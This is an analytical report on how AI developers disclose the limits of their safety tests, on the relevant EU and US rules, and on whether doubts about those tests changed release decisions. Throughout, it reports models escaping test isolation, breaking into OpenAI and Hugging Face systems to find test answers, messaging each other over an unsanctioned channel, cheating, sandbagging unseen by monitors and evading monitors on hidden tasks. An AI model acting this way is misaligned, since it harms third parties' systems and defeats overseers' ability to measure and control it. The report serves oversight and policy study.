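A checklist measures how well a test is documented, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a badly designed test in perfect detail and score high, while another could run an excellent test, write two lines about it and score low. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that the evidence that matters most to a decision may stay inside the company. More detail about the published tests wouldn't disclose that evidence.

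Detailed descriptions can also be wrong. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected its description of BenchCAD, one of the capability tests in the Fable 5 card. The original description included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the published scores. A reviewer with a checklist would have given that description credit for its detail.

Still, outsiders usually need documentation to find a bad test. Because OpenAI named the format of its virology test, others could see why o1 and o3 had tied. Without such information, they can only see that results disagree. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. Where more than one organisation reported the same measure, the results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Yet 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked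 at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

In matched reports on the same tests, outside organisations supplied 16.6% of the settings and developers supplied none. These figures come from a database that covers mostly ordinary benchmarks and may have missed settings that developers gave only in a long PDF, so they don't show that safety sections omit settings as often. Michael Riegler, who led Simula's review, is one of the paper's many co-authors, so the two sources aren't fully independent. Under the framework that Reuel and colleagues propose, evaluators should report contamination, gaming and awareness, which STREAM doesn't include.

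Longer cards also make caveats harder to find. A caveat on page 195 of a 319-page card is public, but few people will see it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says that the most damaging part of Anthropic's safety story was "under the fold" in the card. Readers found that passage within a day, which suggests that length doesn't always hide things. But what it described affected paying customers, many of whom had a reason to look. Far fewer people have a reason to look for a footnote about which snapshot a biology test used.

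Google published both a short card and a long report for Argon, which could solve this if the short card included the main caveats. According to thezvi, the limitations listed in the 14-page card were general ones such as hallucinations, along with occasional slowdowns and timeouts. The list did not mention that Argon showed much more evaluation awareness than earlier models.

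## What law requires a stated limitation to say

The European Union's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now affect what developers disclose about their safety tests. None of the three clearly requires a developer to tell the public how far a score might understate a model's ability. The EU Code comes closest, but under it developers send most of the detail to a regulator.

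### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

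The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging. Developers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for possible under-elicitation.

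By the time of release, a developer must normally send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. In the report, the developer must explain how testers elicited the model's capabilities, compare scores across versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These rules would fill two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the spring 2025 cards, which lacked example questions and any concrete account of what would change the developer's conclusion.

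A general statement that results are a lower bound would not satisfy these requirements. If a model scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, as GPT-6 Astra did on the virus-shell test, its developer would have to explain why that margin was large enough to allow for error.

The public is entitled to much less. Developers must publish only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information. The rule doesn't specifically require the summary to include the limits of the tests, so a general statement that the results are a lower bound would probably be enough. Someone reading a vague caveat in a system card therefore can't tell whether the AI Office has a detailed analysis of the same problem.

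The Code is less exact about which version developers must test. Its use of "model" covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The developer doesn't have to label each score with a checkpoint and date, although the comparison across versions should reveal large differences.

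Outside testing is compulsory unless the new model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the developer looks for qualified testers and can't find any. Testers must have adequate time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks. METR had 10 with Claude Opus 5.5, and Apollo Research had three days with Astra. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. It suggests that query access alone might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability might call for access to some of the model's internal workings. A developer could argue that a short test was adequate, but the AI Office would at least learn how much time and access the testers had.

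### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish this in a system card, so the largest companies' cards are now partly legal disclosures.

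The law doesn't mention elicitation, checkpoints or evaluation awareness. A developer could probably meet the rule on outside evaluators by reporting that Apollo tested the model for three days, without adding that Apollo thought the results were weak evidence. A general statement that evaluation results are a lower bound goes beyond what the reporting rule requires.

New York's law is almost the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to describe their safety frameworks "in detail", a phrase missing from the matching passage in California's law. The requirements for the report on each model are the same. New York could require more later, because its financial regulator can write rules to implement the law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier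 AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that California's agency has no comparably broad power and warns that the federal government may challenge both state laws.

| Rules | In force | What developers must publish about tests | Maximum penalty | Is a general lower-bound statement enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | A high-level summary, where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | Probably for the public summary, but not for the AI Office |
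| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside involvement | $1 million per violation | Yes, unless the card is misleading |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes, unless the card is misleading |

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They define this as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The ban doesn't apply to statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California Assembly committee analysis lists that exception among the late amendments to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

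Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 75% on a weapons test, below the 80% threshold, and adds that better elicitation could raise the score. If its staff have already reached 85% by giving the model a search tool, the caveat is literally true but presents a known result as only a possibility, which would be hard to defend as reasonable. If nobody has tried the search tool, the same caveat is probably safe. The ban therefore penalises developers more clearly for hiding a bad result than for failing to look for one.

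A developer must also follow its own safety framework and can face the same penalties for breaking it, which could make promises about elicitation or sandbagging enforceable. But Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" at decisive points in these frameworks, and a state would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

Sandbagging might be a reportable incident. California and New York require developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both states exclude deception in a test designed to elicit it, but a biology test isn't designed to do that. A developer that discovered covert sandbagging on such a test might therefore have to report it within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. However, the reports are exempt from public-records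 laws, and developers can't report sandbagging that their monitors miss.

### What securities law counts as a warning

US securities law has had a stricter test for caveats since 1995. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act protects companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. One way to qualify for this safe harbour is to accompany the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results differ from it.

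In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court explained why a generic warning fails. In May 2001, American Express had told investors that it expected losses on its high-yield debt to be substantially lower for the rest of the year. Two months later it announced a charge of $826 million. The company had warned that the high-yield sector might deteriorate and cause further losses. The court considered this close to boilerplate, because it amounted to saying that the portfolio would lose money if it got worse. The company had also kept the same wording after learning of new problems, which undermined its argument that it had tailored the warning to the forecast. American Express still won, because the law separately protects a company that didn't know its forecast was false, and the shareholders hadn't alleged enough facts to show that American Express knew.

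OpenAI's lower-bound statement would probably fail the first part of this test. Its wording barely changed between GPT-5.6 and Astra, although OpenAI had learned by then that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by the newer model. The separate admission about sandbagging would do much better because it concerns a particular model and failure.

The test applies to system cards only by analogy. The safe harbour covers forecasts, but a statement that a model is below a threshold describes the present. The safe harbour also excludes initial public offerings, so it wouldn't cover the statements in Anthropic's stock-market filing about its AI research threshold.

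### Whether specific warnings tell investors more

In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured the specificity of the risk sections in companies' annual reports. They used software to count names of people, places and organisations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' underlying risk.

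These are associations, and companies with more news to report may write more specifically. The measure is also crude. A 300-page card full of benchmark percentages would score well even if none of those figures helped readers judge how far the tests could be wrong. The measure would still distinguish the two invented disclosures quoted earlier. The vague one would score zero, and the one reporting that a success rate rose from 40% to 55% would score two items in 30 words.

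Some evidence suggests that the threat of lawsuits improves warnings. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) found that when risk-factor disclosures were voluntary, companies at higher risk of securities litigation described more risk factors, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies at lower risk. The gap narrowed after regulators made the disclosures compulsory, because the lower-risk companies improved. A good warning could win companies in the study the safe harbour, which gave them a reason to be specific. SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer no such explicit reward, although a precise caveat might help a developer show good faith.

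### The risk of admitting too much

Liability for misleading claims encourages developers to add caveats. But a precise caveat also records that the developer knew about a danger, and someone could use that record in court.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that such testing took place under strict control. The caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the unfair-competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. The state is seeking court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according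 to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state cites OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that the attorney general cited nearly a decade of warnings by OpenAI about AI-powered cyberattacks. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

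California also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had given the public. Leaving a known problem out of a system card doesn't keep it from investigators, who can demand internal records, and the omission may itself look deceptive.

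The more worrying way to avoid liability is to not measure the problem. A developer that never compares its tested checkpoint with the released model has no damaging result to publish or hand over, and can still honestly write that the two may differ. The EU Code leaves less room for this because it requires rigorous tests as well as disclosure. It also recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it offers no similar assurance for disclosing the limits of tests.

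### Where the comparison with investors fails

An investor who learns of a risk can sell the shares or pay less for them, and the lower price hurts the company even if most shareholders never read the warning. Most readers of a system card can only stop using the model, which won't protect them from someone else who uses it to attack a hospital or make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues write that the people outside AI companies who bear these risks have "little ability to scrutinize or contest" them.

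Insurers could price some of the danger, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle which AI risks insurance covers. Shareholders in a listed AI company could also price it, but they would care mainly about what an accident cost the company. The harm to everyone else could be far larger, and the company might never have to pay for it.

The comparison is stronger for analysts, because outside reviewers such as METR and Simula do similar work on system cards, and specific caveats help them find mistakes. Developers that follow the EU Code give the AI Office the detail it needs to do the same, and the AI Act gives the Commission the power to act on that information. But most outside reviewers still depend on what developers choose to publish.

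## Whether the stated limits changed release decisions

Disclosure rules can make a developer describe the limits of its tests, but the description matters most if it changes what the developer does with the model. Three things would show that a stated limit changed a release decision: the people who made the decision knew about the limit beforehand, the developer gave it as a reason, and the decision differed from what the test scores alone implied under the developer's own framework.

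The strictest of these checks compares the release decision with the evaluation scores. If a model scores above a threshold, the framework already calls for stronger safeguards, so applying them doesn't show that doubts about the tests affected the decision. If the model scores below the threshold and the developer applies those safeguards anyway, something other than the score led to that decision. Stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a developer decides which ones to publish. Withholding a model also costs revenue, while rewording a risk rating costs almost nothing, so a doubt that is enough to change the rating may not be enough to stop a release.

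### Stronger safeguards when tests couldn't rule out danger

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is the clearest case of a stated limit changing a release decision. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 reached its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It gave this doubt as its reason for releasing the model with the stricter safeguards that apply above the threshold, although it had not established that the model reached it.

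Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of the same model deceived people so readily that it advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic released a later version instead, and said that more training had largely fixed the problem. This is fairly weak evidence that stated limits changed a release decision, because Apollo based its advice on a bad result rather than on doubt about what its tests could show. Anthropic would probably have kept training an early snapshot anyway, so it is also hard to tell how much the advice changed.

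OpenAI made a choice like Anthropic's in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the classification a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5 the next month. An understated biology score is much less dangerous under this approach, because the model gets the High safeguards whatever it scores.

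OpenAI didn't extend the same caution to the next threshold, Critical. It placed GPT-6 Astra below Critical in biology because the scores fell short, although it describes those scores as lower bounds. There is good reason not to apply the precaution automatically, since a developer that always assumed the worst would put every model in the top category. But that doesn't show how large a gap between score and threshold OpenAI considers safe.

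Uncertainty about the evaluations may have influenced how Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. The company judged the model to be below its threshold for novel biological weapons but said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and it still added new biology filters to the public version. The Fable 5.1 card describes these safeguards as "conservatively expanded" compared with those on weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. However, Anthropic also said in the original June card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which would justify the filters even if nobody doubted the tests.

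The Fable 5.1 card describes a more specific doubt about its biology tests. Specialists had tried to get dangerous biological help from a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than those of Mythos 5.1 itself. The tests may therefore have understated the model's capabilities. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence and that it was working to fix the gap in future tests. It kept the same classification and biology safeguards as for Mythos 5. The filters were already broader than the classification required, so a small error would have mattered less, but Anthropic didn't say how large an error the extra coverage could make up for.

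*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, argues that developers act more on their own judgment of the risk than on the written threshold, and these decisions fit that argument. Relying on judgment can make the public safer when the judgment is cautious, but it also makes the threshold a poor guide to a developer's next decision.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. In the system card, Anthropic attributes this decision largely to the model's hacking ability, which included finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic also had many doubts about its tests of the model, but these do not seem to explain the restriction. Testers had seen the model find and exploit such flaws, so the decision didn't depend on whether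 a test score might be too low. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision did not stem from requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In its companion *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

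Anthropic also thought that the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if anyone could use the model. This suggests that the uncertainty would not have prevented a general release if the model had lacked its hacking ability. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a more capable model, with filters against misuse in hacking and biology. The filters addressed the reason given for the earlier restriction, but not errors in Anthropic's training or evaluation processes.

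The restriction still reduced the harm that a mistaken assessment could do. The *Alignment Risk Update* assessed only what the model might do inside Anthropic, where staff were using it heavily, and left out risks from outside use because so few people outside the company had access.

Caution had some effect on the model's internal use. After seeing early signs of strong general ability, Anthropic ran 24 hours of alignment checks before letting staff use the model widely, which it had not done before.

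### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the overall risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe. The wording of that rating changed only slightly over several releases, then changed more in August 2026.

| Assessment | Alignment risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, early 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
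| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (as corrected) | Very low |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Low |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Low |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Low |

On 24 July, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. Six days later, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. The models were running without cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its own tests. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

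Anthropic raised the rating later that month. In the Fable 5.1 card, it says it did so because the incidents had made it more uncertain, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". It is unusual for a company to publish a worse rating than its own reasoning calls for. Before the incidents, the rating had stayed at "very low" even though earlier cards had already described evaluation awareness and other limits of the alignment tests.

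The incidents may not have shown that Claude was pursuing harmful goals, but they did show that it could enter real systems during tests without anyone noticing at the time. That is evidence about how much Anthropic's assessments could miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it says the increase reflects uncertainty, not new evidence.

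The new rating had little visible effect on releases. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with the same rating of "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The company did plan to keep Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, for internal use. Developers keep models internal for many reasons, including cost, so this alone is weak evidence that the higher rating changed a release decision.

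### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic relied on its own alignment tests, its study of the model's internal workings and its monitoring of staff use. This evidence could justify a release without Apollo's results, since Anthropic had seen the model do far more work than Apollo had in its few days of testing.

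Anthropic found it difficult to judge whether its models were close to automating AI research, so it committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Each report had to meet the standard that applied above the AI research threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This was a sensible response to a weak test, because a wrong answer about the threshold would matter less. However, the company published its report after the launch, so outsiders couldn't challenge the argument before customers had the model.

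Anthropic concluded in its February Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, an outside reviewer of that part of the report, found that the judgment on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR didn't say the conclusion was false, but it thought the report did not adequately support it.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the decision-makers also didn't know that an early version had gained unauthorised access to a real third-party system during testing in January. Anthropic discovered this only in August. In July it had reported three other incidents, which it found by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR, and a scan of them revealed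 the January incident. It is impossible to know whether the decision-makers would have acted differently if they had known about it. The incident shows that monitoring and testing can look like independent grounds for confidence when the records behind them are incomplete.

### What the cards had warned of before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a more serious incident in July 2026. While it was testing several models' hacking ability, some of them got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, mainly to find answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model, Internal Model 1, accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released to the public, also took part on a smaller scale.

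OpenAI never intended to release Internal Model 1, so the model had no system card. Readers of the public cards could have learned about similar models, but not about this one, which mattered most. Any document tied to a release has this basic limit, because a model can cause harm before its developer decides whether to release it, or after the developer has decided not to.

The warnings about GPT-5.6 Sol were more relevant. OpenAI's card, published the same month, reported that Sol would probably take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. AISI had caught Sol trying to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reports that METR found so many attempts to cheat that it couldn't confidently assess Sol's capabilities.

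Cheating was also a main cause of the incident. Testers had treated it largely as a measurement problem, because a model that finds the answers elsewhere gets a score it hasn't earned. The incident showed that cheating could also be a security problem if the model looked for those answers on another company's computer. The published warnings had therefore identified the right tendency but given little idea of how far a model might go to cheat.

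A flaw in the test made the tendency worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident, over a channel they weren't supposed to have. Unsolvable tasks were already known to lower scores, but here they also gave very persistent models a reason to keep looking for a way around the rules.

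OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, which is normal when testers want to see full ability. It later built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around this test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how Sol behaves for ordinary customers, but a much better one to the danger of running capability tests, since the steps that bring out more of a model's ability can also weaken protection.

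In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication between models and cases of forbidden internet access. Its findings had not reached the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July. They did not understand the problem's significance, and the company restarted the cybersecurity tests after partial repairs.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests either. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably a somewhat generous guide to how the system would do on a new incident, because OpenAI used its investigation of this one to improve the monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

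OpenAI's response went much further than any response to a caveat in a system card. The company locked away Internal Model 1 and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also required chain-of-thought monitoring of all training and tests that involve tools. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff should now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

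Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused a pre-release model after it escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI described that pause a day before disclosing its role in the Hugging Face break-in. In both cases, the company acted after a model had done something in the real world.

### GPT-6 Astra

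OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the Hugging Face incident. By then, it had observed that Astra could underperform on tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it, and Apollo had judged its own alignment results to be weak evidence. OpenAI's safety overview discloses the monitoring problem and gives several reasons for releasing the model, mainly that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol and that the company had added more protection.

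The comparison with Sol is useful if customers would otherwise keep using Sol. Replacing it with a model that breaks rules less often should make them safer, even if neither model is safe. But Astra is more capable, so it can do more damage when it breaks a rule. Sol is also a low standard, since it had just taken part in a break-in, although under weaker safeguards than customers get. The comparison alone would justify the release only if it showed that Astra's better behaviour outweighs its greater ability to cause harm, and OpenAI's overview doesn't include that calculation.

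The extra monitoring is better evidence that a decision changed. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and says this takes significant computing power. Monitoring real use partly makes up for tests that a model can recognise, because it doesn't depend on a convincing imitation of real work. But OpenAI presents the monitoring as additional protection, and doesn't say it was added because Apollo's results or OpenAI's own alignment tests were uninformative.

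Monitoring also does not solve every problem OpenAI disclosed, because the monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. If the model rarely tries to evade the monitors on its own, they should still catch a lot of unwanted behavior, particularly when it shows in the model's actions. They would be much less useful against a model that deliberately did poor work.

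Astra's strictest safeguards were for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had rated the model Critical. They included tighter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, and an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. High hacking scores and expert assessments were enough to require these safeguards. In biology and AI self-improvement, OpenAI's classifications depended on low scores, and the admission about sandbagging did not change them.

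### Claude Fable 5.2 and the threshold for faster research

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it again based its argument on the previous assessment. According to Thezvi, the card lists what had changed since the August Risk Report: the new model was better at acting covertly, and its greater abilities had weakened some of the supporting claims. Anthropic thought enough other arguments still supported its conclusions, so it continued to rate the alignment risk "low".

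This method is efficient for a company that releases a model every month or two, and it shows readers what is new. Thezvi objects that a developer can dismiss each small change and keep using an argument after it has stopped being believable. The Fable 5.1 card includes one such change. In a test of whether a model could complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts with its written reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% in both settings, against the weaker monitor in use when it came out. Anthropic reasonably decided that this mixed result didn't significantly weaken its case. But several such results in a row could add up to a significant change, and a comparison with only the latest report might never reveal it.

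The most contested decision concerned the threshold for automated AI research. According to the Fable 5.1 card, a model can meet this threshold in either of two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or there could be a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that is probably due to automation. Anthropic counts acceleration as dramatic if the pace of progress doubles.

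METR thought it unlikely that the version of the model it tested could fully automate research at Anthropic, so the dispute is about the pace of progress. The review by thezvi gives the estimate as 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was at least 2 in 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits.

The refits show how much the answer depends on the choice of benchmarks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic combined results from many benchmarks into one capability index, then repeated the calculation on random selections of 80% of them. If it did the same in November, 32 out of 100 refits does not mean a 32% probability that the true figure is at least 2, because selections that share most of their benchmarks tend to give similar results. For a simple average, results from such selections vary only about half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. The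 true uncertainty could therefore extend beyond the interval in both directions.

Anthropic concluded that the threshold was not met, and said in the card that it believed internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. The best estimate was below 2, and about two-thirds of the refits also gave a figure below 2. Even a figure above 2 would not have shown that the threshold was met, because the index measures progress from all causes, including more computing power and staff, while the threshold concerns acceleration due to automation. Anthropic also pointed to tasks on which the model still fell short of human researchers.

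Critics read the same numbers as failing to rule out the threshold. The upper end of the interval is 14% above 2, and thezvi argues that Anthropic couldn't confidently claim the true figure was below 2. He cites a METR report, published a few days earlier, which estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model, so it applies only roughly to Mythos 5.2. He also thinks the model's remaining weaknesses look fairly easy to overcome.

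Anthropic had also changed its interpretation of the index. In September, it described the jump in ability with Mythos Preview as a one-time event and used this as evidence against a lasting acceleration. In November, it said that a change in slope now fitted the data better. This removed the argument that had strengthened the September conclusion, and the new estimate was just below the threshold.

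On 10 November, the day after the release, Anthropic updated its stock-market filing to say it had met the threshold. In an earlier amended filing, it had said only that it might meet the threshold soon and that no current model had exceeded it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In the new version, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic explained that the threshold applies when it "observe[s] or expect[s]" enough acceleration. It based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

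The two documents can be reconciled, because the card assessed Mythos 5.2's effect on the pace of research, while the filing took account of future or unreleased models. On this reading, Anthropic was being cautious by declaring the threshold met before it had measured a doubling. It had acknowledged in September that its measurements lag behind events, so waiting for a clear result would risk finding out too late.

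But the policy included the words "or expect" on both days. If on 10 November Anthropic expected a doubling, it very probably expected one on 9 November, when it published a card saying that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic told investors that Mythos 5.2 had not itself caused a doubling but that the company expected one soon. That narrower statement would also have been accurate in the card, which omitted it.

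Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently in this case than it had in 2025. It applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 that year because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. In 2026, almost a third of the refits for Mythos 5.2 were at or above the threshold for faster research, but Anthropic treated that threshold as unmet in the card. The policy had changed in between, and the two thresholds call for different safeguards, so the decisions needn't follow the same rule. Still, under its 2025 standard, Anthropic would have had to declare the research threshold met before it released Fable 5.2.
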